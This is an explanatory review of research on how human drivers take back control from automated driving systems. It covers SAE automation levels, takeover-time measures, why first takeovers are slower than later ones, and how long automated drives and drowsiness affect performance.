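# Drivers' first takeover after long periods of reliable automated driving

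## What is asked of a driver when automated driving stops working?

Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads, but almost all still need a driver to step in when the automation cannot handle a situation. Researchers call the driver's return to steering or braking a takeover. After a long period of reliable automated driving, a driver's first unexpected takeover tends to be slower and less safe than later ones, and some drivers do not act at all. The reasons are harder to determine, partly because a first takeover usually differs from a second in several ways.

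### What each level of automation requires

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Research on takeovers mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3.

Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains fully responsible for the driving. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives and watches the road. The driver may do something else, such as read or watch a film, but must take control when the car signals for it. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body, a Level 3 driver does not have to monitor the road or supervise the system but must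 always be available to resume driving. SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, calls this person a "fallback-ready user" for as long as the automation is on.

People do not always fill these roles. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

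Level 2 is the level of automation most people can buy. According to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times. Mercedes was the first German luxury brand to offer Level 3 but then backed away from it, according to *מרצדס מסבירה מדוע ההבטחה לנהיגה אוטונומית הקדימה את זמנה* (2026), an article on the Israeli motoring site icar. The company's newer system can drive from door to door through city streets, but Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver must supervise it directly and keep both hands on the wheel, as DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. As such systems improve, drivers will go longer between interventions but will still have the same duty to watch.

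### Warned and unwarned events

In a lead-vehicle cut-out, the vehicle that an automated car is following suddenly changes lane and reveals a stationary car ahead. Researchers often use this scenario because the driver has little time to respond and the right response, braking or steering, is obvious.

What the driver faces depends on what the automation does next. It may issue a takeover request, which is a chime, seat vibration or message telling the driver to take control. In a silent failure, a component that should have detected the stationary car malfunctions, and the driver gets no warning. In a system limitation, everything works as designed, but the system was never built to recognise a stationary object in the lane. Some limitations trigger a takeover request because the car can detect that it is reaching the edge of its abilities, while others occur without warning.

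A silent failure and an unwarned limitation look the same to the driver because the car drives on in both cases. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) distinguish them in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* because manufacturers declare limitations in advance, often in the car's manual. An experimenter can therefore explain a limitation to drivers beforehand and test whether the knowledge helps, which is impossible with a malfunction that nobody has foreseen.

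Most measurements of takeover time describe drivers whom the car has warned, while the typical owner of an automated car is supposed to notice trouble unaided. The largest pooled analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), pools 520 average response times from 129 studies. The car had issued a takeover request for all but 34 of those averages, and only 62 came from Level 2.

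### From noticing to acting

A takeover starts when the driver notices a signal from the car or something unusual on the road. Drivers who were looking elsewhere turn their eyes to the road and work out what is happening. They put down whatever they were holding, bring their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, decide whether to brake or steer, and then act. These steps can overlap, and drivers may have a hand on the wheel well before they understand the situation.

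Researchers time these steps separately. Pipkorn and colleagues examined video frame by frame to find the first sign of surprise (such as a changed expression or a neck stretched for a better view), the first touch of the wheel and the start of steering. They used a signal from the brake pedal to identify the start of braking. Researchers also describe how involved a driver is before a takeover. A driver "in the loop" is controlling the car and monitoring the road. One who has given up physical control but still monitors the road is "on the loop", and one who has stopped monitoring is "out of the loop". In the original scheme, these are points on a continuum.

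The physical steps seem more predictable. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready barely changed across scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore end their timing at the driver's first conscious input. Many laboratories identify this input by a threshold, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

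Takeover time, the field's main measure, is the number of seconds from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first steering, braking or button input. The time budget is the time from the same starting point to the collision or other limit. Takeover quality is how safe the response is, and researchers judge it by crashes, the smallest time to collision, and how harshly the driver braked or steered.

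Takeover time depends partly on how much time drivers are given, so it is not simply a measure of ability. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the average was 2.72 seconds, but individual study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, people had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign and did so in 0.87 seconds. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown and people took almost 20 seconds. Grasping a steering wheel doesn't take that long, so these drivers were using the extra time they had.

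A fast takeover can for the same reason be a bad sign. *Take over!*, a simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds at 120 km/h. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times as 2.10 and 2.89 seconds. Drivers with the tighter budget were about 0.8 seconds quicker, but had only 2.9 seconds left to avoid the obstacle, compared with 4.1 for the others. Zhang and colleagues include this among several experiments in which drivers under pressure responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. A driver who swerves at once may not know what is in the next lane. With more time, people check their mirrors and settle into a proper driving position first.

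Average takeover time also leaves out drivers who never respond, so it looks better than it should. Crash counts avoid this problem, but finer measures of takeover quality can mislead too. A comfortable-looking minimum time to collision, for example, may be the result of slamming on the brakes. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use and no agreed standard. Recommended time budgets also vary, from 5 to 15 seconds across the studies in their table.

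### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

Nearly all the evidence comes from driving simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a collision without hurting anyone and present exactly the same event to every participant. But participants know they are safe, which may make them slower to take over than they would be on a road. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly even where the exact takeover times do not apply to real traffic.

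Some groups use a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, a test car that seems to drive itself but has a hidden or rear-seat driver. Pipkorn and colleagues analysed experiments on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg, in which participants rode in a Volvo with a safety driver in the back. After 30 minutes, the robot-controlled car in front changed lane to reveal either a garbage bag or an inflatable "balloon" car. In the wider series of experiments, about a third of the drivers hit the obstacle. With this setup, researchers can have the automation run perfectly for half an hour and then fail on cue. But the speeds were moderate (70 km/h at most), and each participant can be surprised only once.

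Researchers can't put an obstacle in front of an unsuspecting driver on public roads, where the traffic and danger are real, so they have to collect takeovers as they happen. Liang and colleagues cite a set of 1,143 such cases from four manufacturers and calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the pooled experiments. The drivers, events and record-keeping also differed, so this gap doesn't show that real roads make people twice as quick.

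### Why the first failure is a special case

The worry that good automation leads to poor takeovers is older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves operators of industrial processes to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong, but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. Physical skills fade without use, and a process that has gone wrong is likely to require more skill than usual, so by this argument a more reliable system leaves its operator less ready to take over.

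Applied to cars, the idea is that drivers handle the first failure after the automation has run without fault worse than later ones. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled broadly fit this pattern, with people taking over about one second faster the second time than the first. But a poor first takeover has at least three possible explanations, and a single experiment can easily fail to separate them.

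One possibility is that the driver has never seen this car fail, does not expect it to, and has to work out what is going on. Another is that the driver's attention or readiness has gradually declined because the automation has run for a long time. The driver may also be drowsy or busy with something else, which has large effects of its own. In the same pooled analysis, holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time. Having had one's eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, though this figure rests on five studies at most.

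If everyone in an experiment drives for an hour on a monotonous road and then responds badly to one obstacle, the cause could be the novelty of the event, the length of the drive, or drowsiness, which probably affected some of them. Length and drowsiness are particularly hard to separate because, as Liang and colleagues note, prolonged passive monitoring causes fatigue, and sustained fatigue can turn into drowsiness. To isolate one factor, researchers have to vary it and hold the others constant, for instance by giving the same first failure to some drivers after five minutes and to others after an hour, while checking how sleepy they are. The cause matters because practice might solve a problem of novelty but would do little for a driver who is falling asleep.

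Pooling studies does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues thought the duration of automated driving was likely to matter, but they had to leave it out because so many papers did not report it. In 92 of their 129 studies, the same participants also went through more than one condition, which tends to teach drivers to expect trouble.

How much can expectation do by itself? Research on ordinary manual driving gives an idea, since there the driver has been in control all along. In 2000 the human-factors researcher Marc Green published a much-cited review of how long drivers take to brake. Green, in *Driver Reaction Time*, a later summary, gives these best estimates for daylight and good visibility:

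| What the driver expects | Perceiving and deciding | Moving the foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to a likely need to brake | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Unexpected but common signal, such as brake lights ahead | just over 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.25 s |
| Surprise, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

A surprised driver takes about twice as long to respond as an alert one. The driver's foot moves almost as fast, and nearly all of the extra time goes to interpreting the strange event and choosing between braking and steering.

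Green now warns readers against treating these numbers as standard values, and other researchers have disputed them. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, recount an early objection that even very surprised drivers can brake within a second if the situation is urgent enough. Their study of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes supports this objection. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the vehicle ahead was visibly growing in their field of view at a certain rate, and sooner when the danger was greater. So 1.5 seconds is not a fixed reaction time for surprised drivers, and a fair test of the effect of expectation has to keep the urgency the same. Johansson and Rumar, in *Drivers' brake reaction times*, had tried to isolate this effect by testing one small group of drivers repeatedly, both when they anticipated the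 signal and when it surprised them. They then used the ratio between the two results to correct the times of a much larger group that had expected the signal.

The top and bottom rows of Green's table differ by about 0.8 seconds, nearly as much as the one-second difference between first and second takeovers. Green's drivers were already driving, without automation. The two figures come from different tasks, so their similarity proves little. Still, a slow first takeover is weak evidence that a long automated drive has made the driver less alert, unless the study also shows how the same surprise affects someone who has not had the long drive.

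## How much slower is a driver's first takeover than the second?

A driver's first takeover is on average about one second slower than the second, according to a pooled analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. That is a large difference, given that the overall mean takeover time is 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in one second. But the estimate rests on less evidence than the size of the data set suggests, and published averages probably make first takeovers look faster than they are.

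### Where the one-second figure comes from

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' second takeovers were, on average, 1.00 second faster than their first. They used studies that had measured both, some by asking people to take over twice in one drive and others by repeating the same scenario in a second drive. They calculated the difference between the two averages within each study, because studies also differ from one another in time budgets, warnings and much else. They then averaged these differences, giving every study equal weight regardless of its number of participants.

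The one-second figure comes from between 6 and 17 of the paper's 129 studies. The paper tested the repetition effect with a signed-rank test, which estimates how likely such a pattern would be if repetition made no difference and each study were as likely to find a slower second takeover as a faster one. Under that assumption, six studies would all point the same way with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03. With five studies, the lowest value the test can give is about 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect was significant (p < 0.05), so it must rest on at least six studies, and none of the paper's comparisons had more than 17.

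It also comes from only one of the paper's three methods. The other two, a correlation analysis and a regression model, used all 520 averages, but Zhang and colleagues did not include prior experience among the 18 variables they coded for them. Urgency and handheld devices, by contrast, had clear effects in all three analyses.

Still, the effect is large compared with others in the same analysis. Of the significant differences that Zhang and colleagues highlight, only a longer time budget (1.35 seconds) and a handheld device (1.33 seconds) had larger effects. A hands-free visual task, such as watching a film on a mounted screen, added 0.29 seconds.

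The difference between a driver's first and second takeover times combines several effects, because experimenters cannot randomise the order. By the second takeover, drivers know that the car can fail. They have also practised the movements, may recognise the obstacle, and have had longer to get used to the simulator. They may also be more tired, which would slow them down and hide some of the improvement.

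Drivers took over 0.54 seconds faster when they could predict a takeover request, for example because requests came at regular intervals or the weather was getting worse. That is about half of the one-second difference between first and second takeovers, so expectation may account for some of the gain. But the 0.54-second figure comes from at most five studies, which may not be the ones behind the one-second figure. This is too little evidence to conclude that expectation explains half the effect and practice the rest.

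Other experiments suggest that drivers get faster at several steps of the takeover. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 83 articles on takeovers. In one experiment it cites, repetition shortened the time drivers needed to look at the road and to get their hands and feet ready. In another, drivers who heard a generic alert improved more between the first and second takeover than drivers whose alert also included a description of the situation or an instruction. Drivers may spend part of the first delay working out what they are supposed to do.

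### Faster and also safer

If repetition only made people hastier, as a tight time budget does, the second takeover would be no improvement. The evidence suggests otherwise.

Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, used 753 takeovers in driving simulators to build regression models, which estimate how much each factor contributes to an outcome when the other factors stay the same. Of the six factors, the number of takeovers so far, the time budget and traffic density had a strong influence, while the driver's age, the lane and the non-driving task explained little. They then tested the models on another 729 takeovers from five experiments, mostly by other researchers. The models accurately predicted takeover time, smallest time to collision and the probability of a crash, but were only moderately good at predicting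 whether drivers would brake.

McDonald and colleagues cite this work and two other experiments as showing that drivers crash less often when a takeover scenario is repeated. Repetition also left drivers with more time to collision, and in some experiments they braked and steered more gently. Drivers therefore get both quicker and safer with repetition, whereas a tight time budget makes them quicker but less safe. So drivers are probably not slower in their first takeover just because they are carefully using the time available.

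Drivers improve less with each additional takeover. *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (Gold, 2016), an earlier doctoral thesis also based on 753 takeovers, found that the learning effect among 203 drivers followed a logarithmic trend. On such a curve, drivers improve as much between the second and fourth takeovers as between the fourth and eighth. Gold's repetition variable runs from 2 to 20, which suggests that a practice takeover counted as the first. If so, the data exclude the steepest part of the curve, between the first takeover and the second.

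According to Zhang and colleagues, all six experiments behind the published models used the same emergency, in which two crashed vehicles blocked the driver's lane. A driver who meets this scene for the fifth time may have learned more about recognising it than about taking over in general. It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a different failure, such as a car that drifts out of its lane on a bend.

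McDonald and colleagues found effects of repetition in nearly every study they reviewed, and judged it the strongest of the driver-related factors, which include age, trust, fatigue and alcohol. In one experiment they list, the benefit did not appear to depend on the driver's age or on traffic density. They give the average gain as 1.1 seconds, a figure taken from a 2018 version of the analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Gold's experiments probably overlap with that analysis too, so the three works support one another less than they seem to.

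McDonald and colleagues also point out that repetition has similar effects in manual driving emergencies. Drivers who have never used automation also do worse the first time, so automation alone can't explain the gap between first and second takeovers.

Newer reviews mostly address other questions. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, repeat the finding about prior takeovers, but they group 36 simulator papers by experimental conditions rather than produce a new estimate. Liang and colleagues concentrate on how much time drivers need. A later analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, sets out to measure the effects of road environment, traffic, automation level, displays and alerts, but not of repetition. Zhang and colleagues' one-second estimate from 2019 therefore still seems to be the best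 available, even though they stopped searching for studies in December 2018.

### Why published averages hide the first takeover

Most published takeover times mix first takeovers with later ones, because researchers tested the same people repeatedly in 92 of the 129 pooled studies. If a driver takes 3.5 seconds the first time and 2.5 seconds every time after that, the average is 3.0 seconds over two takeovers and 2.67 seconds over six. The six-takeover average underestimates the first takeover time by more than 0.8 seconds.

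The experiments still serve their original purpose. A researcher can make a reasonably fair comparison of two warning sounds by varying their order, so that each gets its share of first takeovers. But the average is misleading as an estimate of the time a typical driver needs. Green made a similar point about braking research in 2000, noting that most studies ran several trials per person to get more data and so recorded shorter times.

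The first takeover in a data set is often not the driver's first. Soares and colleagues report that almost all the experiments they reviewed began with a practice drive, usually one in which participants switched between manual and automated driving. Participants need this practice because few have used a simulator or a highly automated car before. But many "first" takeovers are therefore the driver's first emergency after rehearsing the handover. Explanation or practice beforehand may already have removed some of the first-time delay, as an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues suggests.

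The averages also leave out drivers who never respond. Researchers can't record responses longer than the time budget either, because a driver who would have braked after 8 seconds has already crashed if the obstacle was 5 seconds away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their averages too low.

One participant in Gold's thesis did not notice the takeover request, although the 75-decibel sound was clearly audible and designed to follow US guidelines. Gold excluded that takeover from the data. One case among more than 750 hardly changes an average, but it is the kind of case that leads to a crash. Crash counts would include such people, yet only 8 of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported a crash rate.

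### What one second means for the slowest drivers

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual takeovers can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. A modest change in the average can greatly affect how many drivers run out of time.

The numbers in this example are assumed, not measured in an experiment. Suppose first takeovers take 3.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 1.2 seconds, and second takeovers average 2.5 seconds. If the SD is the same fraction of the mean both times, it is 0.86 seconds for second takeovers. This assumption has some support, because the mean and the SD rose together closely (a correlation of 0.82) across 397 of the averages that Zhang and colleagues collected.

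Assume also that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of slow responses, as human response times generally do. Two numbers describe it, the centre μ and the spread σ of the logarithms. For first takeovers:

- σ² = ln(1 + (1.2 / 3.5)²) = 0.111, so σ = 0.333
- μ = ln(3.5) − 0.111 / 2 = 1.197

To find the share of drivers who need more than 5 seconds, calculate how far ln(5) lies above the centre, in units of σ:

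- (ln(5) − 1.197) / 0.333 = 1.24

In a bell curve, about 11% of cases lie more than 1.24 standard deviations above the mean. For second takeovers, σ is unchanged because the ratio of SD to mean is the same, but μ falls to 0.861. ln(5) is then 2.25 standard deviations above μ, so only about 1.2% of drivers take longer than 5 seconds. Using ln(7) instead gives the shares for a 7-second time budget.

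| | Mean | SD | Slower than 5 s | Slower than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover | 3.5 s | 1.2 s | about 11% | about 1.2% |
| Second takeover | 2.5 s | 0.86 s | about 1.2% | about 0.06% |

Out of 1,000 drivers with a 5-second time budget, roughly 108 would take over too late the first time and 12 the second time. That is a drop of almost nine-tenths, even though the average takeover time falls by less than a third. Two extra seconds would help drivers on their first takeover about as much as having done one before.

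The percentages depend heavily on the shape of the tail, and real tails may be longer than the one in the illustration. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time is typically about 12% higher than the median, based on the 14 studies in the pooled analysis that reported both. In the illustration it is only 6% higher. A lognormal distribution with the same means and a 12% gap would put about 16% of first takeovers and 5% of second ones beyond 5 seconds, so first takeovers would be late about three times as often as second ones, rather than nine times as often.

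The calculation is also optimistic in two ways. First, drivers who start to brake 4.9 seconds into a 5-second budget will still hit the obstacle, so more people would crash than the table implies. Second, the calculation uses the same distribution of takeover times for both budgets, which isn't quite right because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. McDonald and colleagues estimate that each additional second of budget adds about 0.27 seconds to the takeover time, so a 7-second budget would prevent somewhat fewer late responses than the table suggests.

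Missing drivers can distort this comparison. In the same example, if everyone who needs more than 5 seconds crashes and drops out of the data, the remaining first takeovers average 3.2 seconds. Hardly any second takeovers drop out, so their average is still almost 2.5 seconds. A researcher would measure a difference of about 0.7 seconds, although the true difference is one second.

### How long the automation had been running

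The drivers in these studies differ in some ways from owners of partially automated cars. Most of the drivers studied responded to a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues also excluded experiments that required participants to keep at least one hand on the wheel, as some cars now require.

The more serious gap is that most of these first takeovers came after only minutes of automated driving. An experimenter who wants several takeovers from each participant in one session has to space them closely, and some of Gold's drivers reached 20. The pooled analysis has no figures for duration, but one experiment that McDonald and colleagues cite on fatigue compared the 5th minute of automated driving with the 20th. Someone who commutes in an automated car may go for months before it first fails. The one-second difference shows how much a driver gains from one recent takeover, but it can't show whether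 the first would have been even slower after an hour or a year of driving without a fault.

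## Does a longer stretch of flawless driving make the takeover worse?

An hour of uninterrupted automated driving seems to make the next takeover slower and rougher, but takeovers after 15 to 30 minutes differ little from those after 5. The evidence comes from a handful of small experiments. All of them used a takeover request, and in several, the drivers had already taken over at least once before the long period began.

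### An hour of films

In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019), 30 people watched a film of their choice in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. The automation ran for 10 minutes, then for an hour, then for another 10 minutes, and each period ended with a takeover request. After the hour, drivers reacted more slowly, swerved more sharply and were drowsier than after a 10-minute period. The delay was about half a second, according to *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), a test-track study of the same question.

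All 30 drivers went through the periods in the same order, so by the end of the hour they had already taken over once that day. The experiment shows how a longer wait affects people who know they may have to take over, but not how they would have handled a first takeover after an hour.

The fixed order also makes the effect of duration harder to estimate. People usually take over faster the second time, so comparing the hour with the first short period probably understates the harm. Comparing it with the last short period probably overstates it, because by then the drivers had already taken over twice. Total time in the simulator is a less likely explanation for the poor result after the hour, since total time was longest at the end of the last period. Bourrelly and colleagues concluded that several short periods are better than one long one, which would make little sense if only total time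 mattered.

### Fourteen minutes on a test track

Pipkorn and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Seventeen Volvo employees sat in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle on a test track and played a game on a tablet while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. Each driver had one automated period of 4.5 minutes and one of 14 minutes, and about half had the long period first. At the end of each period, the drivers heard a tone, felt the seat belt tighten and saw a message. They then had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. A few seconds later, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a row of traffic cones, which they had to steer through.

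Drivers took an average of 3.53 seconds to take over after the long period of automated driving and 2.91 seconds after the short one. Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering at least as early as they had when driving manually. Pipkorn and colleagues found no clear evidence that duration affected speed, acceleration or steering.

Even the slower takeovers may have had little to do with fatigue. After the long period, four drivers released the buttons too soon and had to try again, which nobody did after the short one. Without those four, the average after the long period falls to 3.12 seconds, only 0.2 seconds above the average after the short one. The drivers may have forgotten the instruction, or been so absorbed in the game that they clicked the buttons as they would in an ordinary car. It could also be chance, since four mistakes that were equally likely in either period would all fall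 in the same one about one time in eight.

However, three drivers, all after the long period, had not yet both put their hands on the wheel and switched off the automation when the cones came into view. They had about four seconds left, which was enough at this speed.

### Speed, warning and setting

The test track left drivers more room for error than the simulated roads. In the simulator experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues discuss, drivers typically met a broken-down vehicle at more than 100 km/h. The sideways acceleration needed to follow a given curve rises with the square of the speed, so it is (120/70)² = 2.9 times as high at 120 km/h as at 70. After 14 minutes of automation, the drivers on the track reached an average peak of 1.57 m/s². The same path at 120 km/h would require about 4.6 m/s², and Pipkorn and colleagues count steering as evasive above roughly 4. A slightly clumsy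 response that does no harm on the track could therefore be dangerous on a motorway.

The warning also came earlier than in many simulator experiments, where the obstacle appears at the same moment as the takeover request. In those experiments, a driver who takes over half a second later has half a second less to avoid the obstacle. On the track, the cones appeared five to seven seconds after the request. The average driver had finished taking over at least a second and a half before that, so a half-second delay made no difference. The drivers had also practised the route through the cones beforehand.

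However, the time budget alone does not explain the contrast. Bourrelly's drivers had about 10 seconds, much like those on the track, and still did worse after the long period. In a simulator experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2017), drivers had only 6 seconds, and the length of the automated drive made almost no difference. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore doubt that the urgency of the event is the main reason the results differ.

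Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that simulators exaggerate the effects of automation, partly because drivers feel little or none of a real car's motion. In one comparison they cite, people took 1.4 seconds longer to take over in a simulator than on a road. But a simulator that exaggerates all takeover times does not necessarily exaggerate the difference between a short drive and a long one, and some simulator experiments found no effect of duration either. Pipkorn and colleagues propose testing the same long and short periods both on a track and in a simulator, which nobody has done yet.

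A simpler explanation is that 14 minutes is not very long.

### Between five minutes and an hour

Other experiments loosely fit that explanation. Feldhütter and colleagues compared 5 minutes of automated driving with 20. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, takeovers after the longer period were only about 0.1 seconds slower and the driving that followed was no worse.

The first experiment in Radlmayr's Munich doctoral thesis, *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2020), compared takeovers after 5 and 30 minutes of automated driving. The 39 drivers sat in a simulated car travelling at up to 120 km/h and had nothing else to do. Each took over three times, twice after 5 minutes and once after 30, in varying order. The time budget was 7 seconds. They met a crash site, roadworks and a motorway junction where they had to change lanes. One group had no other traffic, and the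 other drove among 20 vehicles per kilometre.

| Average takeover time | First 5-minute period | Second 5-minute period | 30-minute period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road (20 drivers) | 1.76 s | 1.95 s | 2.23 s |
| Traffic (19 drivers) | 2.00 s | 1.99 s | 1.93 s |

The duration of automated driving had no significant effect on takeover time, time to collision, braking or sideways acceleration, while the type of situation mattered far more. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of duration. Across both groups, takeovers after 30 minutes were about 0.2 seconds slower than those after the first 5-minute period. With 39 drivers and takeover times that typically vary by about a second, this figure is uncertain by roughly 0.4 seconds either way. A true delay of half a second, like the one Bourrelly found after an hour, could have gone unnoticed.

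Radlmayr also found that drivers were no faster in their third takeover than in their first, so practice is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of duration here. Drivers usually get faster with repetition, but these drivers may not have improved because they had rehearsed a takeover beforehand and each of the three situations was new to them.

Longer periods gave a different result. In *Is It the Duration of the Ride or the Non-driving Related Task?* (2018), Jarosch and Bengler compared takeovers from two BMW simulator studies that differed only in whether the automation ran for 25 or 50 minutes. Three trained raters scored videos of the takeovers. The duration of the drive seemed to matter more than what the driver had been doing, and Pipkorn and colleagues report that collisions or loss of control were more common after the longer period. Jarosch and Bengler also found large differences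 between individuals, and problems among most participants.

The table puts the experiments in order of their longest period.

| Experiment | Periods compared | Time budget | After the longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipkorn and colleagues | 4.5 and 14 min | 9–11 s | Takeovers about 0.5 s slower, driving hardly different |
| Feldhütter and colleagues | 5 and 20 min | 6 s | Takeovers about 0.1 s slower, driving no worse |
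| Radlmayr | 5 and 30 min | 7 s | No significant difference |
| Jarosch and Bengler | 25 and 50 min | 7 s | More collisions or loss of control |
| Bourrelly and colleagues | 10 and 60 min | about 10 s | Takeovers about 0.5 s slower, sharper swerves |

Driving became clearly worse only in the two experiments with periods of 50 minutes or more. Five experiments are too few to establish a threshold somewhere between 30 and 50 minutes, especially as the drivers' activities ranged from watching films to doing nothing.

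Another simulator experiment casts doubt on a simple link between the length of automated driving and takeover performance. Researchers divided 52 drivers into groups that had 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automation, then gave them 8.3 seconds to take over. The 15-minute group appeared safest overall, although the researchers had expected takeovers to get steadily worse with duration. Performance within the groups was mixed. Drivers in the 5-minute group may still have been getting used to the automation, but with about 13 people per group, a few unusually good or bad drivers could also have produced this pattern.

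This last design has an important advantage over Bourrelly's. Each driver's first takeover request in the experiment came after only one of the four periods, so comparing first takeovers between groups does not mix the effects of duration and practice. However, the groups consist of different people, who vary a great deal.

### Drowsiness

As a fault-free drive goes on, the driver may simultaneously become drowsy, get worse at watching for hazards, and grow more confident that nothing will happen.

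Many researchers measure drowsiness during the drive using PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are at least 80% closed. In Radlmayr's experiment, it was about 5 to 7% at the end of the first 5-minute period and 14 to 15% at the end of the 30-minute one. The spread was very wide, so a few very drowsy drivers probably account for much of the increase. Takeovers did not get measurably worse, and Radlmayr suggests that the takeover request roused drivers enough to compensate. Taking over also seemed to make them more alert for a while.

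In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues kept the duration the same and varied the task to isolate the effect of drowsiness. Their 56 participants, all BMW employees, each completed two 25-minute automated drives. They answered quiz questions on one drive, and on the other they watched a letter appear on a screen every 10 to 15 seconds and touched the screen whenever it was a "p". The letter task made them sleepier, both by their own ratings and by PERCLOS, while the quiz kept them awake.

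The sleepier drivers did not take over worse. When drivers met an accident in their lane, they took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over after the letter task and 3.14 seconds after the quiz. When a sensor failed in a bend, they took 2.47 seconds after the letter task and 2.31 seconds after the quiz. Neither difference was significant, and there was one accident after each task. Jarosch and colleagues thought that a longer drive might show an effect.

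In a 50-minute simulator experiment, 73 participants did either a quiz or a monotonous monitoring task, and those with the monotonous task took over less well. Both groups spent the same time in the automated car, so duration alone cannot explain the difference. The combined results suggest that mild drowsiness does little harm when a warning wakes the driver, but deeper drowsiness does more.

Practice may have biased Jarosch and Bengler's comparison of 25- and 50-minute drives. The 25-minute drives probably came from the experiment with the BMW employees, who each took over twice. If the comparison included their second drives, practice would have made takeovers after 25 minutes look better.

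Another approach is to make drivers tired before they start. Kreuzmair used slight sleep deprivation and an undemanding drive to produce set levels of fatigue. According to Radlmayr's thesis, this led to minor changes in takeover quality. UDV, the accident research department of the German insurers' association, planned an experiment with four groups of 15 drivers to separate lack of sleep from long driving time. Two groups were short of sleep and drove at a time of day when people are naturally tired. The researchers triggered the critical event once these drivers showed signs of tiredness, such as closing their eyes for about a second. The other two groups had slept normally and met the event after about an hour, however tired they were. In each pair, one group used automation and the other drove manually.

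The manual groups are useful because an hour at the wheel is tiring even without automation. If rested drivers respond just as slowly after an hour of manual driving, there is no reason to attribute the delay to automation. If they respond faster, part of the difference may be that their hands and feet are already on the controls. Pipkorn and colleagues recommend giving drivers time to get physically ready before the hazard appears, so that researchers can separate the time needed to reach the controls from any loss of alertness.

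### Declining watchfulness

A driver can be wide awake and still miss things. Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals, tends to decline during long monitoring tasks. This decline cannot explain why Bourrelly's drivers did worse after an hour, because they were watching films and did not have to monitor the road. It matters most in partial automation, where the driver has to find the hazard without a takeover request.

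In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes how the researchers then tested 60 more drivers to find out why. The simulated car drove through fog on a straight rural road, passing a stopped car at an intersection every two or four seconds. Only about one in 19 of the stopped cars was dangerous, meaning its front end stuck out 38 centimetres into the participant's lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second.

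After the first 10 minutes, drivers became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to press the button. They detected fewer dangerous cars and also had fewer false alarms, meaning button presses for safe cars. Reluctance alone would lower both rates without changing drivers' ability to distinguish the two kinds of car. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, compares correct detections with false alarms to measure that ability separately from reluctance.

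Some of the reluctance probably came from the training, in which one car in ten was dangerous. People may have become more reluctant during the real drive as they learned that dangerous cars were now rarer. This does not explain why they also got worse at telling safe cars from dangerous ones.

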